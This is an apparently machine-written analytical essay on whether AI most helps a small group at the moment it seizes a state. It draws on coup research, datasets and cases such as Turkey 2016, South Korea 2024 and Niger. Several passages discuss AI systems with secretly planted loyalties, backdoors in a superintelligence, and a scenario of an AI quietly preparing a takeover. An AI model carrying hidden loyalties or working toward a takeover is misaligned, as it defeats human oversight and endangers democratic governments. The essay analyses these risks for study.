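# Whether AI Matters Most at the Moment Power Is Seized: Speed, Network Attacks and Strikes on Leaders

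## The claim that AI matters most when power is seized

An AI-enabled coup is an attempt by a small group to take over a state using advanced AI to do planning, hacking, persuasion or fighting that has until now required many people. Research on such coups is recent. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, told the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours that the subject was "surprisingly neglected" and that very few people worked on it full time. The existing literature covers how AI could help a small group take power and how it could help that group keep it, but little of it compares the size of the two effects.

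Whether AI matters most when power is seized affects when defenders have to act. If AI mainly helps established rulers, there are still chances to resist in the years after a takeover, though they shrink as AI spreads. If it mainly helps people seize power, defense depends on arrangements made beforehand, because there may be only minutes or hours to use them.

### Seizure, consolidation and entrenchment

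In a seizure, a group takes control of a state by illegal means. The seizure ends when the armed forces and officials obey the group. Consolidation follows over months or years, as the new rulers remove rivals and secure obedience. The rulers are entrenched once nobody can realistically remove them.

A group can get through one stage and fail at the next, as when it seizes power but can't consolidate it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of an AI safety podcast, Davidson gives the example of a military coup in Ghana whose leaders met such widespread dissatisfaction that they ended up handing the country back to a more democratic government. The Chinese Communist Party has held power since the late 1940s, yet Davidson argued to 80,000 Hours that it still lacks absolute control, because many soldiers would refuse a truly terrible order and because the Party has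 to keep the people who run the economy content. On that account, the Party has consolidated its power without becoming fully entrenched.

The claim about speed fits some illegal ways of taking power better than others. In a coup, soldiers or other state insiders try to take control of the state by force or the threat of force. On 11 September 1973, the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers this coup as a historical parallel for a sudden takeover by an AI system. Six months before the coup, Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent, but this did not stop the army from defecting.

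In a self-coup, someone who already heads the government illegally seizes more power. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez won office. Over the next ten to twenty years, it lost nearly all its checks and balances. Davidson concedes that it is hard to say exactly when such a process becomes a coup. Seizure and consolidation overlap because the leader holds legal authority throughout and uses each gain to make the next.

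A decapitation strike is an attack that kills, captures or isolates a state's top leaders in order to paralyse it. When a foreign power carries one out, the attackers are not insiders and may have no plan to govern. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, attributes two such operations in 2026 to an "AI-first" turn in American military doctrine: the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the strike on Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in February. They come closest to a recent test of what a fast strike on leaders can do, but a foreign strike becomes a seizure of power only if some group then gets the state to obey it.

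### The view that AI does most for rulers already in power

Most writers on AI and power put the greatest danger after the takeover. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems able to do all of their work would end that dependence. A ruler could defeat a general strike by replacing the strikers, and could later replace the people who had supported the coup, even the ruler's closest allies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this would leave the new rulers with an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power", and that coup leaders could potentially stay in place indefinitely.

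Finnveden had already worked out the far end of this argument with Riedel and Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they ask how long an institution could then last. Their argument runs in steps:

- Digital error correction lets an institution store a detailed record of its goals without loss, and copies in many places protect the record against any local accident.
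- The institution hands its work to AI systems instead of people, whose own desires always differ somewhat from the institution's. To stop the systems from drifting, it can test them in simulated situations, put hard decisions to a freshly reset copy, or take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different histories.
- An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance can afford to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

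They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. This is a claim about feasibility, and they say little about how likely it is. They also assume that the institution is already dominant, and their argument doesn't cover how it became so. Their work can therefore show that AI would help enormously with entrenchment, but not that it would help less with seizure.

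Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't rank the stages either, and most of their report is about ways of seizing power. But the kind of change they describe supports the common view. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without advanced AI, so AI help with a coup would often make something that already happens easier, while a ruler who needs nobody would be new. A coup by one person with no human helpers, which they also think possible, would be new as well. 80,000 Hours' overview, *Extreme power concentration*, leans the same way. It treats AI-enabled concentration of power as probably self-reinforcing, because those who hold power would use their advantage in AI to secure it, and it treats the takeover of a government as one step on what might still be a long path to full control.

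### The opposing claim in five premises

The opposing claim is that AI changes the seizure more than anything that comes after it. The argument is about time, and it has five premises:

1. A seizure is a race. Defenders need time to learn what is happening, agree on a response and reach the units that will carry it out, and the plotters win if they finish first.
2. AI can silence a government's command networks, meaning the people, equipment and links through which it gives orders to its forces and learns whether they obey.
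3. AI can find a state's leaders and detain or kill them within minutes.
4. An attack on networks and leaders together closes the response window, which is the time between the first sign of a seizure and the point at which resistance can no longer reverse it.
5. Whoever closes the response window gains control of the state.

Davidson's account of coups gives good support to the first premise. It follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh in treating coups as contests over what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. The argument needs both kinds of attack because of the fourth premise. A government that has lost only its networks can still put its president in front of a camera, and one that has lost only its president can tell every garrison that a deputy is now in charge. Units are left without orders, and without anyone they recognise as entitled to give them, only if the government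 loses both at once.

Premises 2 and 3 are about what machines can do, so better machines could make them true where they are now false. Better machines could not do this for premise 5, which is about people. A garrison that hears nothing from the capital has not changed sides. It is one of the uncommitted forces, the military and police units that have joined neither camp and are waiting to see who will win, and the attackers still need it to obey them or at least stay in barracks. Someone could therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still deny that the attackers end up governing anything.

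Even if all five premises are true and AI transforms the seizure of power, it could still change the later stages more. A defender of the claim therefore also needs an argument about those stages, and the most natural one concerns timing. AI that can hack or track people may arrive well before AI that can replace an army, a civil service and a workforce. Until those replacements exist, a new ruler depends on people much as old rulers did.

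The claim also fits some seizures much better than others. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he finds it hard to see how an elected American leader could quickly reach absolute control by removing checks and balances, even with superhuman help in winning elections. Constitutional change needs supermajorities in both houses of Congress, senators face election only every six years, and the states must also agree. Opponents of such a gradual self-coup would have more than minutes or hours to respond. The five premises describe a sudden action, so they apply to military coups, abrupt self-coups and, in part, foreign strikes.

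### Who comes near the claim

No author appears to defend the strong form in full, with all five premises and the comparison. Several hold pieces of it.

The phrase closest to this claim is "snap coups", from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), which sorts expert opinion into three camps. One camp, which the paper calls the dominance doctrine, expects the first state to build artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain) to gain such an advantage that it could neutralise every rival's defences with little effort. The military means it lists include cyberattacks that might completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and massive, tightly coordinated swarms of autonomous drones. These are close to premises 2 and 3, although the writers surveyed have wars between states in mind.

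Amadori and colleagues then remark that the winning state might be unstable. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, for instance through a backdoor placed by an engineer or a cyberattack, could subvert any existing political or military authority. Such a seizure would leave almost no time to respond. But they make the point in a few sentences of a survey of other people's opinions, and it assumes a machine far beyond any that exists. They also warn that a group in control of such a machine would be free of political checks and balances, which is a worry about keeping power rather than seizing it. They do not say which worry is greater.

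*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the source of the Chilean parallel, describes a scenario close to premises 1 and 4, in which an AI system prepares a takeover with few detectable signs and then gains power over a short period, leaving people little time for meaningful preparation. The scenario supports the general idea that secrecy and speed together defeat defenders, but because the plotter is the AI, it leaves open whether human plotters with AI tools could achieve either.

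A more modest argument grew out of Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic developed in 2026 and judged too dangerous for public release. Mythos can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and carry out attacks in several stages. Anthropic restricted it to its own staff and a small set of customers, and later gave it to partners such as Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. The argument is that a smaller coalition could cause targeted disruption during a coup, because attacks that once took a team of specialists might take a few people. A group that can disable the right systems at the right moment has less need for overwhelming force. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their most advanced models internally, makes the broader argument that a small group with highly advanced AI might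 not need the many human conspirators that traditional coups require.

Having fewer plotters would matter for premise 1, since any recruit might talk and give defenders an early start, and it would matter for premise 2 as well. It does little for the rest of the argument, because a coalition large enough to disable a network can be much too small to run a ministry or hold a capital. The Mythos argument also concerns access, because a private company now decides who may use such a model and who may prepare against it. Its proponents consider this a nearer danger than a model seizing power by itself.

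Davidson, who has probably written most about these scenarios, is doubtful about a point the strong claim depends on. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked him whether a head of government could carry out a coup with only exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, without loyal AI systems throughout the army. Davidson answered that this was "a lot less clear". He thought the obvious use of such access would be to get loyal AI into the army first. Without that step, the plotters would need something like automated factories secretly making new weapons, which he counted among the more science-fiction possibilities.

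### AI that helps plotters and AI that replaces soldiers

Davidson's doubt depends on a distinction that Forethought also uses to organise its coup scenarios. AI can assist the plotters of an ordinary coup, who must win over human soldiers or keep them out of the way. Or it can run automated forces, robots and drones that could replace soldiers and so need no human consent to act. An autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it, is a component of such a force, but a few autonomous weapons in a human army do not make one.

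When AI only assists, premises 1 to 4 are most interesting and premise 5 is weakest. Speed matters a great deal because human units are watching one another, and a plot that stalls may collapse. A cyberattack can stop a government's orders from arriving, and forged messages might even persuade some officers that the coup has already won, but the attack cannot make a brigade march. The attackers gain some hours of confusion and must use that time to get people to obey.

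With automated forces, premise 2 would involve something closer to capture than silencing. A successful attack on the systems that control robot units could disable some and turn others against the government, giving the plotter troops. Forethought judged in April 2025 that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for this, but added that a later generation might share flaws if one company's AI had designed most of it. Automation also makes premise 5 much easier to believe. Davidson points out that human armies are very reluctant to fire on their own civilians, which constrains coup leaders who face mass protests, whereas machines that simply follow instructions would fire. The whole army would not have to be automated. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough if 10 percent of its AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing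 in a constitutional crisis.

This supports the strong claim less than it seems to, because automated forces make AI matter more for holding power as well as for seizing it. A robot unit that can take the capital can also guard it the following year, break strikes and watch the people whose cooperation rulers used to need. The technology that makes premise 5 plausible is also what the common view relies on to explain entrenchment. The strong claim differs most from the common view where AI only assists, and there its defenders have to explain how a few hours of surprise would let the plotters go on to govern.

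Automated forces could also mean that the decisive moment comes before the seizure. Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI: systems designed to obey one person's orders, systems with hidden loyalties, hacking, and the secret construction of a private force. Only hacking looks much like the sudden blow described in the five premises. The others consist mostly of preparation, through procurement, training or manufacturing. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that someone could plant a secret loyalty when an AI company first develops superhuman systems, and that those systems might not pass it on to military machines until years later. Defenders would then have had years to respond, but no sign of the threat.

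## How coups succeed and how long their opponents have had to respond

The first premise of the opposing claim is that a seizure of power is a race between plotters and defenders. Most people who have studied coups agree that speed helps, but they disagree about what the plotters are racing to do. In the older view, plotters need physical control of installations, or of the units that could stop them. In a newer view, which Naunihal Singh set out in *Seizing Power* (2014), they need to convince other officers that the coup has already won. A fast attack by machines would plainly help plotters take physical control, but it is less clear how much it would help them convince other officers.

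### Seizing installations and blocking troops

In *Technique du coup d'état* (Paris, 1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte argued that technique is important in a coup. His hero is Trotsky in Petrograd in October 1917. Other Bolsheviks object that they can't win without the trade unions and a general strike, and Malaparte's Trotsky answers that an insurrection is an engine, a matter for technical experts. Small trained squads then take the telephone exchange, the telegraph office, the railway stations and the power plants. The ministers are still in the Winter Palace, but their orders reach nobody. Malaparte thought this method would work anywhere. In the chapter available as Tikhanov Library's *Wolfgang Kapp*, he writes that Trotsky would have used the same tactics even if conditions in Russia had been different.

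Malaparte's *Technique of the Coup d'État* is probably the earliest version of the idea that an attack on command networks can hand over a state, but the book is weak evidence for that idea. Álvaro de Diego (2017) judges it more a literary stunt than a rigorous manual, and adds that in 1931 Malaparte was seeking an ambassador's post from the fascist regime. Malaparte's German example also works against him. In March 1920 mutinous troops marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Malaparte uses Kapp's failure to argue that people planning a coup should think about technique rather than politics. But Kapp failed largely because of a general strike. Even if his soldiers had occupied every power station in Berlin, they would have needed the strikers to run them.

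Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, the revised edition of a handbook from 1968, gives a better reason for hurrying. He argues that plotters turn one part of the state against the rest, and that they are in most danger after they have revealed themselves and before they control the machinery of state, because resistance in one place can set off a chain reaction elsewhere. He therefore advises them to keep the transition as short as possible and to deal beforehand with the forces that could intervene. Most of an army isn't among those forces, since a division on a distant border can't reach the capital in time. Quinlivan (1999), who studied how regimes in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves, thought the book had shaped nearly everyone's thinking about coups.

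If Luttwak is right, the first premise holds because resistance can't spread to a unit that hasn't heard of it, which also fits the rest of the argument. But in the preface to the 2016 edition, he changes his mind about one target, arguing that seizing "the radio station" now gains plotters little. He also treats guns as an aid to persuasion. Both points bring him somewhat closer to Singh's view.

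### Joining the side that looks likely to win

Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. He rejects the common views that it is like a battle, which the stronger and more skilful side should win, or like an election, which the side that more officers agree with should win. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of a coordination game, in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, and so chooses according to beliefs about what they will do. An officer who dislikes the plotters may join them because he expects everyone else to. The plotters' main task is therefore to bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them. *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, reports that Singh calls this "making a fact".

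On this theory, it makes sense for plotters to try to seize the broadcaster early, and the wording of their announcement matters a lot. A speech about the government's failings wastes the opportunity, while a plain statement that the armed forces have taken over may come true because people believe it. The theory also helps to explain why coups kill relatively few people. Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that officers told Singh in interviews that they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Such officers tend to give up once they think they have lost.

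Singh's most striking case is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed even though its leaders had the military high command behind them and had put President Mikhail Gorbachev under guard at the outset. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises Singh's explanation. Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the junta was decrepit and that soldiers were leaving it in great numbers. The junta became almost certain that its troops would disobey, cancelled its attack on the parliament at the last moment, and collapsed soon afterwards.

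Singh's evidence comes partly from 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups, and he reconstructs seven attempts in Ghana in detail. He also compiled a list of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He counted an attempt if some part of the military, police or security forces acted explicitly to overthrow the government, and a success if a substantively different government took over and the old one stayed out for at least a week (rules quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). In these data, success is associated with the plotters' rank and with the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country. Singh thinks both work by affecting what officers believe. Officers find a general's claim to have the army behind him more credible than a captain's, and they expect a coup to succeed where earlier ones usually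 have.

The statistics don't establish this reading. Sutton points out that a higher rank may bring more troops and weapons, in which case the same correlation fits the battle view. The Strategy Bridge review finds a similar problem in Singh's account of the 1967 attempt in Ghana. Singh says it nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the message, but it fell apart when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Rabinowitz also doubts that messaging comes first, because the regime's unpopularity might be what makes a plotter's message credible.

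Orbach objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one African country, and that starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. He adds two cases of his own, and both bear directly on speed:

- On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. In the early afternoon, with Hitler's fate still uncertain, their assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many colleagues. But they had failed to take the radio stations. When the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced in the late afternoon that Hitler was alive, even earlier supporters began to desert. Orbach thinks soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not have followed the plotters while Hitler lived, whatever they believed about each other.
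- In February 1936, junior officers in Tokyo with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. For some hours, undecided officers seemed to be leaning their way. Then the emperor ordered his generals to suppress the revolt, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if they didn't. Nobody who mattered could support the rebels after that. The generals still took three days to finish, because they wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

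The Tokyo rebels had moved faster than their opponents by any physical measure. They lost because they left untouched the one person every soldier thought was entitled to command. A defender of the strong claim could fairly reply that they struck the wrong people, but then speed is not what matters most. Plotters also have to know whose word the army would accept as final, and in some countries that could be any of several people.

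### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne built the dataset that most later work starts from in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They merged 14 earlier lists, checked the entries against news archives and discarded about 800 that did not fit their definition. They count only illegal and overt attempts by insiders to unseat the chief executive, and they treat an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Later datasets report similar figures. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require plotters to hold power for ten days, and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* runs to 2023.

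| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 50.5% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |
| Cline Center | 1945–2023 | 795 | 443 | 55.7% |

These counts agree partly because they share definitions and sources. Monty and Donna Marshall's list, which Albrecht and colleagues compare with their own, has 210 successes in 530 attempts, or 40 percent. The success rate also varies over shorter periods. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, while Pew Research Center (2017), using a tally with many more failures, found that only a quarter of the 24 attempts up to that point in the 2010s had. Both samples are so small that they are weak evidence of a trend.

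The definitions leave out cases that matter here. Powell and Thyne exclude operations in which foreigners are the main actors, so the capture of Maduro and the strike on Khamenei would not count. They also removed 52 self-coups and exclude plots that a government uncovered before anyone moved. The Cline Center records 205 such conspiracies, but the table leaves them out. The usual success rate therefore omits the defenders who had the most warning.

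Success varies most clearly with who leads the coup. Albrecht and colleagues separate elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, from combat officers, who have no share in political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 percent. The study classifies officers by political standing rather than by rank alone. Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt counts as a combat officers' coup even though a general took part, and his 1954 coup counts as an elite one because he was by then a member of the junta. Singh, who sorts by rank, also found that higher-ranking officers were more likely to succeed.

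This counts against the expectation that AI will turn a small outside group into a likely winner. A dozen majors with excellent hacking tools would still have only a major's rank. If the gap comes from troops and weapons, as Sutton suggests it might, AI could perhaps make up some of it. If it comes from the standing a chief of staff has before the coup begins, AI would have to fake that standing, which is harder. Capozza (2026) takes the second view in *When Coups Win*, arguing that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often.

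Capozza also offers an explanation for why the rate sits near one half. Plotters choose when to launch, and they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor guide to the strength of the regimes they attack. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) starts from the same puzzle, noting that attempts have become rarer while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. It lists four possible explanations for the decline in attempts: stronger regimes, weaker incentives to rebel, changes in information and changes in how plotters coordinate.

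If Capozza is right, better tools for plotters would mainly lead to more attempts, some of them in countries where nobody has tried for generations. The success rate could stay near half. The historical rate would also be a poor guide for rich democracies. Only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts took place in Europe. Anderson similarly argues that a country where bloodless coups are routine needs a different theoretical analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy.

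### A worked example of an officer's choice

The following calculation is illustrative and uses made-up numbers. Suppose an officer must either join a coup or resist it. Ending up on the winning side is worth 1 to him. If he joins and the coup fails, he loses L. If he resists and the coup succeeds, he loses M. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. On average, joining is then worth p − (1 − p)L, and resisting is worth (1 − p) − pM. Joining is the better bet when

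p > (1 + L) / (2 + L + M).

If L = 4 and M = 1, the government punishes traitors much harder than the plotters would punish loyalists, and the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. An officer who gives the coup a 60 percent chance of success therefore resists it.

Now suppose a strike on the leaders leaves no one to punish disloyalty, and L falls to 1. The threshold drops to 0.5, and the same officer joins, although he still puts the coup's chances at 60 percent. He also joins if L stays at 4 but plotters who control information raise p, his estimate of those chances, to 75 percent with a convincing broadcast.

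Real officers can also wait. Suppose staying in barracks has a payoff of 0. With L = 4 and M = 1, an officer does better by joining than by waiting only if p is above 0.8, and better by resisting than by waiting only if p is below 0.5. Between those values he waits, as one of the uncommitted forces, and whether that helps the plotters depends on who already controls the government. If L falls to 1, there is no longer a range of p in which he waits.

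The example makes the attack look easier than it is. Killing a president lowers L only if the strike leaves nobody who could plausibly punish the officer next month, such as a deputy, a court or a loyal general. Silencing the government doesn't raise p, and the same attack may also stop the plotters' own messages. Plotters also can't simply raise M to frighten people into joining. Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps a coup only up to a point, past which officers decide that a junta so feared isn't worth joining.

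In practice, p also depends on what other officers do, and each of them is estimating the same thing. A few visible defections can therefore shift everyone's estimate at once. This is the best reason to think the opening hours matter so much, and it applies to the defenders' first public statement as much as to the plotters' first attack.

### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish government had some warning. On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, an army officer went to the national intelligence agency and reported that plotters meant to abduct its head. By about half past six, the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, had ordered military aircraft to stay on the ground. The plotters had planned to start at three in the morning. Afraid of discovery, they brought the start forward to the evening. Press and official accounts differ by some minutes on what followed, but the order is clear:

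- At about 22:00, soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul, and jets flew low over Ankara.
- Just after 23:00, Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım told a television channel by phone that a group within the military was attempting an illegal action.
- Shortly after midnight, a presenter on state television read out the plotters' statement that the armed forces had taken control.
- At about 00:25, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the nation on CNN Türk through a video call on a phone, and asked people to go out into the streets.
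- At about 03:20, he landed in Istanbul.
- At about 06:40, the soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge surrendered.

The Turkish government spoke about an hour after the first visible move, and about an hour before the plotters did. The soldiers captured the state broadcaster TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*, as The Strategy Bridge review points out, but they still couldn't convince people that the coup had succeeded. Orbach thinks this makes Singh's emphasis on the broadcast outdated, since nobody can monopolise information in a country with many channels and social media. He also attributes the coup's failure to the crowds that surrounded the tanks and to the opposition parties, all of which denounced the coup.

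A faster first strike might have caught Erdoğan, since commandos reached his hotel on the coast only after he had left. Without him, the crowds might have been smaller, and officers waiting to see which side would win might have thought the coup more likely to succeed. But the prime minister had already spoken publicly, Akar refused to cooperate even as the plotters' prisoner, and the commander of the First Army in Istanbul rejected the coup on television. Silencing all of them would have taken many simultaneous strikes, and with human soldiers that meant involving many more people who might reveal the plot. One person had already revealed it, which made the plotters rush and send soldiers into the streets while the country was awake, and moving faster after the launch could not have undone that leak.

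### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's case is an abrupt self-coup, so by Powell and Thyne's rules it would not appear in their data. Yoon Suk Yeol was already president, and he used the power to declare martial law against a National Assembly that the opposition controlled. Opposition lawmakers had warned publicly some months before that he might do this, and his government had denied it. On the night itself, most of them learned of it from television, along with everybody else:

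- At about 22:27 on 3 December, Yoon declared martial law in a televised address. Within about half an hour, the leaders of both main parties had spoken against it, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, was calling people to the Assembly in a live stream.
- From 23:00, a military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police blocked the gates, and some lawmakers climbed the fence.
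- Shortly before midnight, special forces began to land at the Assembly by helicopter. An officer at the command that defends the capital had held up their clearance to enter Seoul's airspace for about 40 minutes.
- Around 00:30, soldiers broke windows to get into the building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture.
- At about 01:00 on 4 December, all 190 lawmakers present voted to demand an end to martial law.
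- At about 04:30, Yoon lifted it.

The defenders needed roughly two and a half hours from the first public sign to the decisive act. They were quick because the constitution already provided a response. It obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it, so 151 people knew where to go and what to do.

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It found that he had ordered commanders to bring the lawmakers out of the chamber, and it rejected his defence that he had declared martial law as a warning to the opposition. The judges said the Assembly could vote in time because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively.

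In South Korea, a faster first strike could have mattered a great deal. Troops in the chamber by 22:30 might have stopped the vote. So might an attack that cut phones and live streams for three hours, since lawmakers used both to gather. It's harder to say what would have followed. Yoon would have had an empty parliament, an angry public in the capital and soldiers who had shown no desire to remove elected politicians by force. The case is perhaps the best support for the first premise, because the margin was so thin. But part of that margin came from the soldiers' reluctance, and an earlier start would not have made them more willing.

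### Niger, July 2023 and August 2026

In Niger, the plotters seized the president within minutes, but his defenders had more than a day to respond. In the early hours of 26 July 2023, members of the Presidential Guard, commanded by General Abdourahamane Tchiani, shut President Mohamed Bazoum in his residence. That morning, the presidency announced on social media that guards had begun a movement against the republic, and that the army was ready to attack them if they didn't back down. Bazoum's supporters marched towards the palace, and the guards fired to disperse them. It was late evening before a group of officers said on national television that they had removed him.

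On 27 July, the army command announced that it accepted the officers' declaration, saying it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between units and to protect the president and his family. Tchiani presented himself as head of state the next day. By then Bazoum had posted a defiant message online, and he kept speaking to foreign leaders by phone from captivity.

A faster strike would have changed almost nothing, because the guard already held its target before anyone could react. The plotters did not need to cut communications either. The government learned of the coup and spoke out quickly, and it had units it could order to attack. It lost because the army's leaders decided that fighting for a captive president was worse than accepting his removal. If the guards had killed Bazoum, they would have removed one of the army's two stated reasons for standing aside. In the terms of the example above,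 a dead president might lower L for the officers deciding whom to join, but the plotters only needed loyal officers to do nothing, and holding the president alive gave those officers a reason to stay out.

Three years later, Tchiani faced a coup attempt himself, when soldiers attacked sites across the capital, Niamey, on the night of 28 to 29 August 2026. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), an analysis by the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, reports that junior officers and frontline soldiers appear to have been involved, some of them from the south-west, where Islamist insurgents have inflicted heavy losses. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), citing state media, puts the number of soldiers involved in the hundreds.

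allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026) gives the hours. The first shots came at about one in the morning, and the fighting spread to the presidential palace, the airport and an air base beside it. State television went off the air for a little over an hour. According to Profile's *В Нигере подавили мятеж военнослужащих на авиабазе в Ниамее* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Reuters, the mutineers held the broadcaster that morning, but the palace stayed in government hands. The Presidential Guard counterattacked with soldiers and drones from Africa Corps, the Russian force stationed at the base, and retook it in the early evening.

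The soldiers' demands were still unknown after the fighting, so it isn't certain that this was a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added it to their dataset. If it was one, the two cases closely fit the statistical pattern. In 2023 a political insider with a guard unit inside the palace walls won with little fighting. In 2026 hundreds of outsiders attacked several places at once. They took the television station and part of an air base by surprise, but the army did not join them, and they lost within a day.

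### How long the response window has been

| Case | First public sign | Turning point | Time between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 2016 | Troops on the bridges, about 22:00 | Soldiers on the bridge surrender, about 06:40 | Under 9 hours | Failed |
| South Korea 2024 | Yoon's address, about 22:27 | Assembly votes, about 01:00 | About 2.5 hours | Failed |
| Niger 2023 | Presidency's announcement, morning of 26 July | Army command accepts the coup, 27 July | About a day | Succeeded |
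| Niger 2026 | First shots, about 01:00 | Loyal forces retake the air base, early evening | 16 to 18 hours | Failed |

In all four cases the contest stayed open for hours, and in two it lasted days, about three in Moscow in 1991 and into a fourth in Tokyo in 1936. These are rough measures of the response window, because nobody can tell that it has closed until afterwards. In Turkey and South Korea, the defenders may have had more time than they needed. The cases are famous and were chosen because they are well documented, so they are a poor guide to coups that ended before anyone outside the palace noticed.

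Defenders have had to do three things in this time. First, they have had to learn what was happening, which took minutes in South Korea, while defenders in Turkey already knew. Second, they have had to speak out, which took about half an hour in South Korea and an hour in Turkey. Third, someone with forces or a recognised legal power has had to act. An attack on networks and leaders could plausibly make the first two steps much longer, and the South Korean timings suggest that even an hour's delay can be decisive.

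Part of the time opponents have to respond comes from officers who haven't yet chosen a side. Plotters can't eliminate that time by striking faster, because they are waiting for those officers too. What the officers do depends on who seems to be governing in the meantime. In Niger in 2023, the president was a prisoner, and the coup looked more settled with every hour the army did nothing. In Turkey in 2016, the president appeared on television, and by dawn the soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge could see that nobody was coming to join them.

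## Cutting command and communication networks

In South Korea, an attack that shut down phone service and live streams for an hour might have kept lawmakers from voting down martial law. The second premise of the opposing claim is that AI can do the same to a government's whole command network, which also includes military radio, landlines, satellite links and people who know whom to call when the usual links fail.

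Nobody has publicly tested whether AI could cut a real government's command and communication networks. The evidence comes from operations in which attackers disrupted communications, with no clear role for AI, and from experiments in which AI models broke into simulated company networks.

### Denial, delay, forgery and takeover

An attack on a command network can have four quite different effects:

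- **Denial** stops messages from arriving. The people at each end usually notice.
- **Delay** makes messages arrive too late to matter. A busy line or a slow system can pass for ordinary trouble, at least until someone tries another route.
- **Forgery** puts false orders or false news in front of people who accept them as genuine.
- **Takeover** gives the attacker control of the system that carries the orders. The attacker can then decide which messages pass and send others with the system's own authority. If the system directs machines, no human recipient gets a chance to doubt the order.

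Premise 2 is about silencing a government, which requires only denial or delay. These are easier than forgery and takeover but less useful to plotters. Silence gives an officer no new reason to think a coup is winning, so the officer in the previous section's worked example who was inclined to wait would keep waiting. It may also alarm him, since losing every link to the capital in peacetime is a sign that something is wrong. Forgery could change what he believes, and takeover could make his beliefs irrelevant, but there is much less evidence that anyone can do either on the scale of a state.

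### Ukraine, Caracas and Tehran

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network that belongs to the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army and police were among its customers. The attackers used the system that managed the modems to send commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept turning. Viasat sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks, and in May the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

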